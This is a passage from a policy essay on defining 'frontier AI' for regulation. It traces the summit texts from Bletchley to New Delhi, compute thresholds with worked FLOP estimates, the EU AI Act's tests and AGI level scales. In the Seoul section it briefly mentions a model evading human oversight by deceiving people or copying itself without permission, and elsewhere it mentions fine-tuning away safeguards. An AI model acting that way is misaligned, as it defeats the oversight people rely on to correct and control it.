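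The open-weight model is also the hardest case for the moving reading. Its abilities roughly match those of the leading closed models a few months earlier. Those closed models counted as frontier AI while they were the best available, and their developers could monitor customers and withdraw access. The definition stops covering similar abilities just as they become harder to control, because anyone can download the open-weight model and nobody can recall it.

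A drafter could fix this by defining "match" to cover any model within, say, a year of the leaders. That would include the open-weight model and still exclude GPT-4. But a sensible cutoff depends on how dangerous year-old models are, which the definition does not address.

### How the term faded from the summit texts

Governments have held three more summits in the series since Bletchley: in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. The number of signatories has grown, but the summit statements no longer define frontier AI.

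| Date | Text | "Frontier" | Original or listed signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Defined, with "today's" | 28 countries, the EU |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Defined, without "today's" | 16 companies |
| May 2024 | Seoul Declaration | Used but not defined | 10 countries, the EU |
| May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Used but not defined | 27 countries, the EU |
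| February 2025 | Paris statement | Not used | 58 countries, the EU, the African Union Commission |
| February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | Not used | 90 countries, the EU, a UN agricultural fund |

### Seoul: company thresholds and ministers' plans

The most precise text from the Seoul summit came from companies. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in a database of AI policy documents, lists 16 signatories, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Their definition of frontier AI follows the UK's but refers to "the most advanced models" without "today's", which favours reading the standard as one that rises as models improve. It leaves out narrow AI. It also covers "models or systems", so a company cannot escape its promises by arguing that the danger lies in the software around its model.

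Each company committed to publishing a safety framework before the Paris summit. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable, and the company would check its models against them. If it could not keep a model's risks below the thresholds, it would not develop or deploy that model.

A company must examine the models that meet the frontier definition, and it uses the thresholds to decide which of them are too dangerous. This is better than using "frontier" to mean both advanced and dangerous. The obvious weakness is that each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government only "as appropriate".

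The promises also apply only to frontier models. Sixteen companies can hardly all have had one of the most advanced models in the world, so on a strict reading some of them promised very little. The companies agreed to assess risks before and during training where appropriate, but an untrained model has no capabilities to compare with those of other models. Before training, a company would therefore have to guess whether its next model would be at the frontier. The UK government had already conceded in its discussion paper that nobody could reliably predict which specific abilities more computation and data would produce.

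More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the update note on the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that many signatories had complied by the Paris summit, but that none presented its framework there.

Governments were vaguer about the term. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the leaders' declaration of 21 May and the ministers' statement of 22 May. Neither defines "frontier". The ministers refer to "current and frontier AI models or systems", which seems to separate frontier models from current ones, whereas the UK definition treats frontier models as the best current ones.

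The ministers were more specific about danger, naming two kinds of capability that could pose severe risks. A model might meaningfully help non-state actors to develop or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to identify thresholds for severe risk and define the capabilities behind it, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. China, Brazil and Ireland had joined the Bletchley Declaration but did not sign this statement.

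### "Advanced AI systems" in the Hiroshima Process

The Seoul Declaration also introduced a competing term, "advanced AI systems". Leaders supported the G7's Hiroshima Process code of conduct, whose full title refers to "Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems". In the next sentence, they recognised the particular responsibility of organisations working on "frontier AI". All seven G7 members signed the declaration, but it does not specify whether the two terms cover the same technology.

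The ministers seem to have treated "advanced AI" and "frontier AI" as roughly the same thing. Their statement welcomes a scientific report on the safety of "advanced AI" for its work on the risks of "frontier AI". The difference could still matter to a drafter. The Hiroshima title refers to systems, so it fits a finished product better than a bare model, and "advanced" suggests a wider group than "frontier". For example, most people would call the tenth-best model advanced, but few would put it at the frontier.

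### Paris: a statement without the UK and the United States

French officials called their event the AI Action Summit, and CSIS took "action" to mean the adoption of AI. According to CSIS, the summit had more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries.

The copy of the final statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) does not use the word "frontier" or mention the thresholds and dangerous capabilities that ministers had hoped to define by then. The signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. Their plans included a platform for public interest AI, an observatory on AI's energy use, and a network of observatories on its effects on jobs. The Canadian copy lists 58 countries, while Climate Action, a sustainability organisation, reported 61.

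Another copy, in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), opens with a note limiting the statement to civil uses of AI "in line with the approach of previous Summits". The Bletchley Declaration contains no such limit. If the note correctly describes what governments intended, the summit definition excludes military models, however advanced.

China signed the Paris summit's declaration, but the UK and the United States declined. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* reported that a British spokesperson complained that it offered too little "practical clarity on global governance" and failed to address harder questions about national security. The American government gave no formal reason, according to the Law Gazette, but CSIS reported that it disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice-President JD Vance told the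 summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry", as quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, and that he was "not here to talk about AI safety".

The dropping of the British definition may not explain why Britain refused to sign the statement, because a year later both countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which does not mention the frontier either. Britain's complaint about national security does support that explanation, since the frontier agenda had been largely about biological and cyber attacks.

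### New Delhi: wide support for a voluntary text

The New Delhi Declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) does not contain the words "frontier" or "safety". Participants recognised the importance of security in AI systems and of "industry-led voluntary measures". They took note of a charter on access to AI resources, a collection of successful uses of AI for other countries to copy, and guidance on retraining workers, all of which are voluntary.

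Reports differ on how many countries endorsed the declaration, partly because more joined after the summit and partly because some writers counted organisations as countries. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) gave the total on 21 February as 88 (86 countries and two international organisations). News On AIR's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reported that Bangladesh became the 89th endorser the next day. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that Costa Rica and Guatemala had brought the total to 91 by 24 February.

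The ministry's list now has 92 names, of which 90 are countries and two are organisations, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (a UN agency). *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) gives 92 countries plus the two organisations, which counts the organisations twice.

The word "frontier" still appeared in the title of a separate text signed by companies, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Singh and colleagues count 13 signatories. The Asia Group, a consultancy, names 11 of them, seven of which had also signed at Seoul: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

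The two sets of promises have little in common. In New Delhi the companies agreed to publish anonymised, aggregated data on how people use their AI, so that policymakers can study its effects on jobs and productivity. They also agreed to test their systems better in languages and cultures that developers have neglected. Neither promise involves a danger threshold or a decision to stop.

The meaning of "frontier" had also changed. When India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the commitments, he credited "leading frontier AI companies, along with India's own innovators", DT Next reported. He applied the word to companies rather than models, and his wording puts the Indian signatories in a separate group. This hardly matters for commitments about usage data and language testing, which are useful from any large developer. It would matter a great deal if a later law copied the phrase,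 because a frontier company can sell many ordinary models.

### From safety to economic benefit

Critics argue that the summits have abandoned the problem they were set up to address. Singh and colleagues counted references to AI safety in the main declarations and found 15 at Bletchley, 14 at Seoul, six in Paris and none in New Delhi. Word counts are a crude measure, and one of the Paris references is just the name of the Bletchley summit. But the texts show the same trend, since governments first planned to define dangerous capabilities and later took note of voluntary guides.

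The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with extreme risks, urged countries not to sign the Paris statement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity", according to CSIS. After New Delhi, the institute's policy director, Mark Brakel, complained that delegates had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control more urgently than ever in the corridors, but none of this reached the official outcome. *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reported his remarks and said some attendees felt the event was more like a trade fair than a diplomatic meeting. France announced more than €109 billion of investment at its summit, and India expected over $200 billion within two years.

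Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about AI risk, was more forgiving. He told Nolan that having any commitments at all was a good sign, and he hoped they would eventually lead to binding international agreements.

The organisers reply that more countries needed a voice. Vaishnaw presented the New Delhi commitments as part of a "Global South-led perspective on AI governance", meaning one led by developing countries. Singh and colleagues argue at greater length that most countries will use AI built by others, so they care about whether it works in their languages, what it costs and who controls the computing power behind it. They argue that a summit devoted to frontier safety leaves the agenda to the few countries and companies that build the leading models.

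If frontier AI means models that match today's most advanced, the term covers a few models from a few companies, most of them American or Chinese. At Seoul, ministers accepted a role in managing frontier AI "in our respective jurisdictions", which leaves a country with no frontier developer much less to do. Nolan put the American and Chinese share of the world's AI computing infrastructure at roughly 90%.

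But this is a reason to add subjects to the agenda, not to take safety off it. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, India and Indonesia joined the Bletchley Declaration, and an engineered pathogen would be no less dangerous in a country without an AI industry. Singh and colleagues report that one of India's own working groups proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of tools for testing AI in developing countries. The final declaration has a "Trusted AI Commons" of tools, benchmarks and best practices.

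A simpler explanation is that broad agreement was easier without the contentious parts. CSIS noted that the size of the Paris summit made consensus much harder to reach. By New Delhi, the hosts needed a text that the United States, China, Russia and Iran could all endorse, and some of them would probably have rejected a definition of frontier AI that came with duties.

The next summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, on the theme of "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Its two priorities are AI's contribution to prosperity and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use", which brings back the language of safety but not the term "frontier". The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, Swissinfo reported. When Switzerland's president, Guy Parmelin, announced the Geneva summit, he urged smaller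 nations to organise so that a few major powers do not control AI governance. He also said that the summit would focus on international law and commonly accepted global rules, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. Such rules would need an agreed definition of the AI they cover, and no summit of governments has adopted one since Bletchley.

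## Training compute as the legal test

Several governments use training compute as the test, which avoids having to rank models or compare them with people. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. Training a leading model takes more than 10²⁵ FLOPs, a one followed by 25 zeros.

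Compute appeals to lawmakers largely because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model's abilities. The calculation uses the planned size of the model and the planned amount of training data. It requires no judgement about autonomy, originality or intelligence, and two engineers with the same plans should get roughly the same answer. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold exempts students and most small firms.

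The weakness is that compute measures what went into a model, while the law is usually concerned with what the model can do.

### Counting the operations

Engineers estimate training compute with a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the network makes a prediction, which takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six per parameter per token.

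Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, its training compute comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, the same figure that Meta published. This is above a threshold of 10²⁵ and below one of 10²⁶.

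A developer can check the answer against its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, their speed, the share of time they do useful work, and the length of the run. If 16,000 chips can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and run at 40% of that speed, they take about 65 days to perform 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

A model's size can be a misleading guide to its training compute. Many recent models are divided into parts, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. For these models, N in the formula counts only the parameters used for each token. Kimi K2, released in 2025 by the Chinese developer Moonshot, has a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion at a time. Its training compute on 15.5 trillion tokens works out to about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of that of the smaller model in the example.

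The count also does not reflect the precision of each operation. Chips perform 8-bit arithmetic, which uses shorter numbers, at least twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov put the advantage at 4.4 times for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Two training runs with the same legal total can therefore differ severalfold in duration and cost.

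### The thresholds in law

An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 made the 10²⁶ figure prominent. It required developers to report to the government on models above that threshold, or above 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then legislators elsewhere had begun to copy the 10²⁶ threshold.

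The European Union uses two training-compute thresholds. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. A developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold. Under guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, training compute above 10²³ FLOP indicates that a model is general-purpose, provided that it can also generate language, or images or video from text.

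California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Its enforcement decree includes a 10²⁶ threshold, and the science ministry is to set further criteria. Illinois also has a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

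| Rule | Compute line | What crossing it means | Revenue test |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 (revoked) | 10²⁶ | Reports to the government | None |
| EU guidelines | 10²³ | Sign that a model is general-purpose | None |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Presumption of systemic risk | None |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Frontier model | Over $500 million, for the heavier duties |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Frontier model | Over $500 million |
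| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ | Safety duties, if further criteria are met | None for this test |

Reaching the threshold of 10²³ operations would cost about $140,000 in chip rental, compared with about $14 million for 10²⁵ and about $140 million for 10²⁶. These estimates use the chip speed in the earlier example and assume a rental price of $2 per chip per hour. They exclude failed runs, salaries and data.

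The 400-billion-parameter model would therefore be presumed to pose a systemic risk in the EU but would not be a frontier model in California. The two governments chose different compute thresholds, and neither marks a known point at which models become dangerous.

### What counts towards the total

Developers also use compute after pre-training, the main training run. They fine-tune the model on smaller sets of examples and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the behavior that scored well. A law that counted only pre-training would leave out a growing share of training compute.

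The EU counts the cumulative compute used to train a model. A recital to the AI Act lists pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training material produced by another model. In its guidelines, the Commission asks for an estimate accurate to within 30%. That is close enough for most models, but a developer whose estimate is 9 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations has reason to recalculate, because the true figure could be above the Act's threshold of 10²⁵.

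California's SB 53 counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. It defines a frontier developer as one that has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to exceed the threshold, so a start-up that only makes small changes to another company's frontier model does not qualify.

The Commission addressed the same problem with its one-third rule. A company that modifies another developer's general-purpose model takes on a developer's legal duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, that is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to train a presumed systemic-risk model from scratch. If the company can't find out how much compute the original took, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a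 systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for other general-purpose models.

The rule protects ordinary businesses that adapt a model for customer service or legal research. But it is a poor guide to danger, because someone could make an open-weight model much more harmful by fine-tuning away its safeguards, which can take a tiny fraction of the one-third compute threshold.

### Adding a revenue test

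California also uses a revenue test, under which a frontier developer counts as "large" and has heavier duties if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. New York lawmakers first passed a version of the RAISE Act that relied on the cost of compute, with a threshold of $100 million. Amendments in 2026 brought the Act closer to California's law by adding the revenue test, and kept the 10²⁶ compute threshold. South Korea uses revenue to decide which foreign AI companies must appoint a local representative.

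A revenue test keeps small companies from having to hire compliance staff, but revenue can lag far behind capability. A laboratory with billions from investors and no product on sale has almost no revenue, yet its models may be as powerful as anyone's. California would still class it as a frontier developer but give it only the lighter duties.

Anthropic (2026) closed this gap in the Advanced AI Framework it proposed to governments in June. The framework would cover a company that developed models using more than 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute and either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The FRONTIER Act's tiers also combine revenue with spending.

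### How better algorithms lower the compute needed

A compute threshold stays still while better algorithms and data keep lowering the compute needed for the same ability.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They first needed a common scale, because any single test soon becomes too easy for new models. They took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests and fitted a statistical model that gave each AI model one capability number and each test one difficulty number. They then related capability to training compute:

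capability = k × log(compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To separate the two, the researchers compared models of different sizes within the same family, which shared a training method and differed only in compute. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. With natural logarithms, the compute needed to reach a fixed capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

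At that rate, the compute needed to match the example model would fall below the EU's line after about nine months. It would be 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP after a year, and would fall below the 10²³ indicator for general-purpose models after a little over three years.

The sixfold figure is a central estimate, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold. Most of the uncertainty comes from k. The Llama 2 models alone imply a fourfold gain and the Llama 3.1 models twentyfold, and Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference. They also assumed that efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large training runs, which they had too little data to test. When they looked at the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models, the estimate rose to about ninefold. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) had used a threefold gain.

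| Efficiency gain per year | Compute to match the example after one year | After two years | Time until it falls below 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁴ | 14 months |
| 6× | 6 × 10²⁴ | 1 × 10²⁴ | 9 months |
| 9× | 4 × 10²⁴ | 4.4 × 10²³ | 7 months |

Even the slowest of these rates takes the model below the line in less time than many legislatures need to pass a bill.

Cheaper hardware does not change how many operations a model needs, so it moves no model across the line by itself, but it lets poorer developers afford 10²⁵ operations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the improvement in operations per dollar at about 1.3 times a year, which halves the price in a little under three years. A fixed threshold can therefore become both too narrow, missing new models that match older ones it covered, and too broad, covering companies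 that its drafters did not have in mind.

### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

Leading developers usually keep their training compute secret, so outsiders had to guess how many models were covered by laws with a 10²⁶-operation threshold. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that had advanced the frontier of AI capability. He added that public estimates of training compute had typically been too high, and that better algorithms had contributed more than compute to recent gains.

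The same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs used alone could miss highly capable models, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). As an example, he said that reliance on the threshold had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, outside the scope of regulation.

According to backslashN, McCandlish also clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other work after pre-training, so Anthropic did not get below the threshold by leaving out those stages.

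The disclosure covers only "most" Claude models. Nesov thought it was consistent with Anthropic's strongest lines, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶ operations in training. If so, the company remains a frontier developer under California law, but the duties that apply to each frontier model would not cover its other models, which customers and attackers can also use.

Nesov's figures show how hard it is to check training compute from outside. He had worked backwards from chips and prices to guess that one group of Claude models took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. After the announcement, he revised his assumptions about the number format, the size of the model and the amount of data. A regulator relying on his first estimate would have misjudged whether those models crossed the legal threshold. In practice, regulators depend on developers to report their own totals, at least until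 regulators have the power to inspect the records.

Kaplan's post was mainly about a different measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on loss, and pause at each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A better algorithm lowers the loss even when compute stays the same, so a limit on loss would not weaken as algorithms improve, the way a compute limit does. But pretraining loss does not measure the effects of reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems, and Kaplan counted this among the drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

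### Compute spent after training, and distillation

Users can also make a finished model more capable by letting it work longer. Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can run many attempts in parallel and choose the best. The training total doesn't include any of this computation.

A model uses about two operations per parameter for each token it generates, so the example model needs roughly 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for an answer of 100,000 tokens. A user could pay for a hundred such attempts and might get a far better result, but together they would use less than a millionth as much compute as training did. California, New York and the EU would still classify the model the same way.

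Use-time compute has already affected the pace of progress. Ho and colleagues found that capability among leading models rose about twice as fast after April 2024 as before. All the models that set a new high after October 2024 were reasoning models. Their training also improved, so use-time compute does not explain all of the gain, but a threshold based on training compute alone would reflect only part of it.

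Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", can produce a capable model that falls below a compute threshold. Suppose the example model is the teacher and writes a trillion tokens of training text. At two operations per parameter per token, that takes 8 × 10²³ FLOP. Training a student with 30 billion parameters on this text takes another 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The total is about 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, even if the student has learned much of what the teacher learned from 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training.

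The EU's cumulative count includes the compute used to generate the synthetic text, but this is still far less than the compute used to train the teacher. New York lawmakers tried to address the problem directly in the version of the RAISE Act they passed in June 2025, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. This test depends on where a model's ability came from rather than how much compute its training used, although a regulator would need to know which teacher the developer had used. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their efficiency estimate because their compute totals are hard to compare with those of other models.

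A per-model threshold is also a poor measure of a company's overall resources. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that in the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs came to almost $10 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A company can spend that money on research experiments, or on running thousands of copies of a model, without any single model exceeding the threshold.

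### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept almost all of this, because they take crossing the line to show only that a model deserves a closer look. Officials can't test every model, and a compute threshold gives them an initial short list with almost no effort. The EU's rebuttable presumption fits this view well. According to IT之家, Anthropic also described 10²⁶ as a starting point when it supported SB 53. Under its June framework, a government agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

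That is a good defence if somebody updates the threshold, but the record so far is poor. The 10²⁶ figure appeared in October 2023, and California, New York and South Korea all later adopted it unchanged. EU negotiators agreed on 10²⁵ in December 2023, and the Act still uses that number, although the Commission can amend it without a new law. The one clear revision came before a rule was final, when a number is much easier to change because companies have not yet planned around it. In April 2025 the Commission's draft guidelines proposed 10²² as the indicator for general-purpose models, and the version published three months later used 10²³.

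SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, lists which companies to cover among the decisions the state still has to make. In November 2026, the Governor of California announced recommendations for the next round of safety law in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The main ones concern baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing, emergency shutdowns, and limits on AI that designs its own successors, rather than changes to the compute threshold.

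The most serious attempt to change the threshold is at the federal level, where the dispute is over whether to raise or lower it. Anthropic has been circulating a draft bill in Congress that sets it at 10²⁵ FLOPs. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that this would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", though he thought some of the bill's ideas reasonable for true frontier companies. 24/7 Wall St. reproduced his post in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November he added that 10²⁵ was about 100 times below the compute of leading models and that compliance costs could give well-funded laboratories an advantage over smaller ones, as EconoTimes reported in *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

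Four days later, Anthropic's disclosure weakened the first part of that argument. Some models that advanced the frontier were under 10²⁶, less than ten times the proposed line. The worry about small companies is stronger, since many start-ups can afford $14 million of compute. But to be covered under Anthropic's June framework, a start-up would also have to meet the $500 million revenue test or the $1 billion research test, and very few could. McCandlish expected the lower line to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because he believed the company trained its models more efficiently.

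Sacks and Anthropic want the compute threshold to serve different purposes. A fixed threshold would not serve either for long, because one meant to identify the leading companies should rise as they train larger models, and one meant to catch a particular dangerous ability should fall as training a model with that ability takes less compute.

Lowering the threshold automatically would not work well either. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold each year, an ability that took 10²⁵ operations in December 2023 would take about 4.6 × 10²² three years later. Had the EU lowered its systemic-risk threshold at that rate, it would now be below the threshold for general-purpose models, and the Commission would have to presume that every model above the general-purpose threshold was a systemic risk. Compute would no longer distinguish systemic-risk models from other general-purpose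 models, so officials would have to assess what the models can do.

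## Generality and capability as the legal test

The EU AI Act already requires officials to assess capabilities, because its legal categories rest on what a model can do. The first test is whether a model is general enough to count as general-purpose AI, and the second is whether it is capable enough to pose systemic risk. Training compute creates only a presumption that a model belongs in a category.

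### The EU's two tests

A general-purpose model must display "significant generality" and be capable of "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", according to the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*. Other companies must also be able to build it into a variety of products. The Act sets no minimum number of tasks and no standard of competence. It also has no rule for telling one task from another, so translating from French and translating from Spanish could count as two tasks or one.

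Recital 98 simplifies the test by stating that a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data by predicting parts of that data. This excludes very few models today, since a billion-parameter model is small enough to run on a phone.

The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) offer a better shortcut, combining the 10²³ compute indicator with the kind of output a model produces. A model that meets both criteria can still be too narrow to count as general-purpose, for example if it can only transcribe speech. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains that the guidelines are not binding, but that the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

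The rules on systemic risk apply only to general-purpose models, so a narrow model never reaches the second test, which is capability. A model that only designed proteins would fall outside these rules, regardless of how much compute went into it or how toxic the proteins were. The Bletchley Declaration, which is not legally binding, does cover such a model.

Under the second test, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities". Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of "the most advanced general-purpose AI models". This is nearly the British definition of frontier AI, but it carries legal duties. Providers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

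The European Commission's question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) refers to the most advanced models "at any given point in time", so the EU's threshold rises as models improve. It says less advanced models may also pose systemic risks, for instance because they have a great many users or because a scaffold makes them more capable.

### Notification, rebuttal and designation

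A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the high-impact condition, or after the provider learns that it will. When the condition is met through training compute, the two weeks may begin before training has finished.

The provider can contest the presumption of systemic risk when it notifies the Commission. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), it must show from the model's capabilities that the model poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. The most obvious case is a company that used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model well behind the leaders. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model keeps its systemic-risk status.

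The Commission can also designate a model that nobody has notified, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* first lists the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data, and the training compute. The other criteria are the kinds of input and output the model handles, its results on benchmarks and other evaluations (including its autonomy and the tools it can use), its reach among businesses, and its number of registered users. The Act presumes a high impact on the EU market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

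The annex has no formula for weighing these criteria, so a model might qualify because it is highly capable, even with very few users, or because it has millions of users, even if its capabilities are mediocre.

Suppose a company trains a model with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU's 10²⁵ threshold, and the model matches the leading ones at programming and biology. The presumption of high-impact capabilities does not apply, but the model arguably has them, so the company should notify the Commission anyway. If the company disagrees or keeps quiet, the scientific panel can raise an alert and the Commission can designate the model. The company can ask for a reassessment after six months. On paper, these rules cover the efficient models that a compute threshold misses.

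The route is largely untried. The Commission does not appear to have publicly designated any model as of early December 2026. It gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models only in August 2026, and a provider of a leading model usually has little to gain from disputing the model's status.

The Digital Omnibus amendments, which the Commission proposed in November 2025 partly to postpone the Act's separate rules on high-risk systems, did not change the classification test. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which shows the law as consolidated to 27 July 2026, marks nothing in that article as new or amended. The article still requires the use of "indicators and benchmarks" without naming any.

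### Grading AGI by levels

Researchers have tried to supply the missing measurements, mostly to define AGI. The best-known scale comes from Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023). They reviewed nine earlier definitions. All of them emphasised the range of tasks an AI can do, but some set no standard for how well it must do them. Morris and colleagues argued that AGI requires both range and performance, and graded the two separately.

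| Level | Standard of performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Early rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
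| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

The examples come from the September 2025 version of the paper, although most date from 2023. Physical tasks don't count towards a general AI's level. To qualify for a level, it must perform at that level on most cognitive tasks, including learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.

The scale avoids some problems in the Montevideo definition. It classifies a chess program as superhuman but narrow, so the program need not be called AGI. The comparison group is also clear, because the percentiles refer only to adults who have the skill. For example, a test of English writing compares the AI with people who are fluent and literate in English.

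Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, from ordinary software to a fully autonomous agent, and treat it as a choice about how people use an AI. A company could build an AGI and deploy it only as a tool that answers when asked. Legislators could therefore write separate rules for a model's ability and for the freedom a company gives it.

Morris and colleagues proposed no benchmark for their scale, so it lacks the list of tasks and the pass mark that a regulator would need most. They thought a general AI should have to pass a very high percentage of tasks at a given level, but probably not all of them, and called the exact proportion an open research question. They also left open whether the people AI is compared with may use tools, which matters a great deal for a task such as statistics.

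Showing that an AI has not reached a level is easier than showing that it has, because a tester only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the AI cannot. This helps a sceptic more than a regulator, who has to decide how much testing is enough.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, identifies another gap, the lack of a fixed procedure for changing the levels or their benchmarks. Google DeepMind has already renamed the fourth level, formerly "Virtuoso". That change was not substantive, but a statute that simply adopted the scale would let a company revise the terms of its own regulation. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), by researchers at the company, has since proposed a taxonomy of the cognitive abilities an AGI should match. The taxonomy may fill in the list of tasks, but it would not settle who should control that list.

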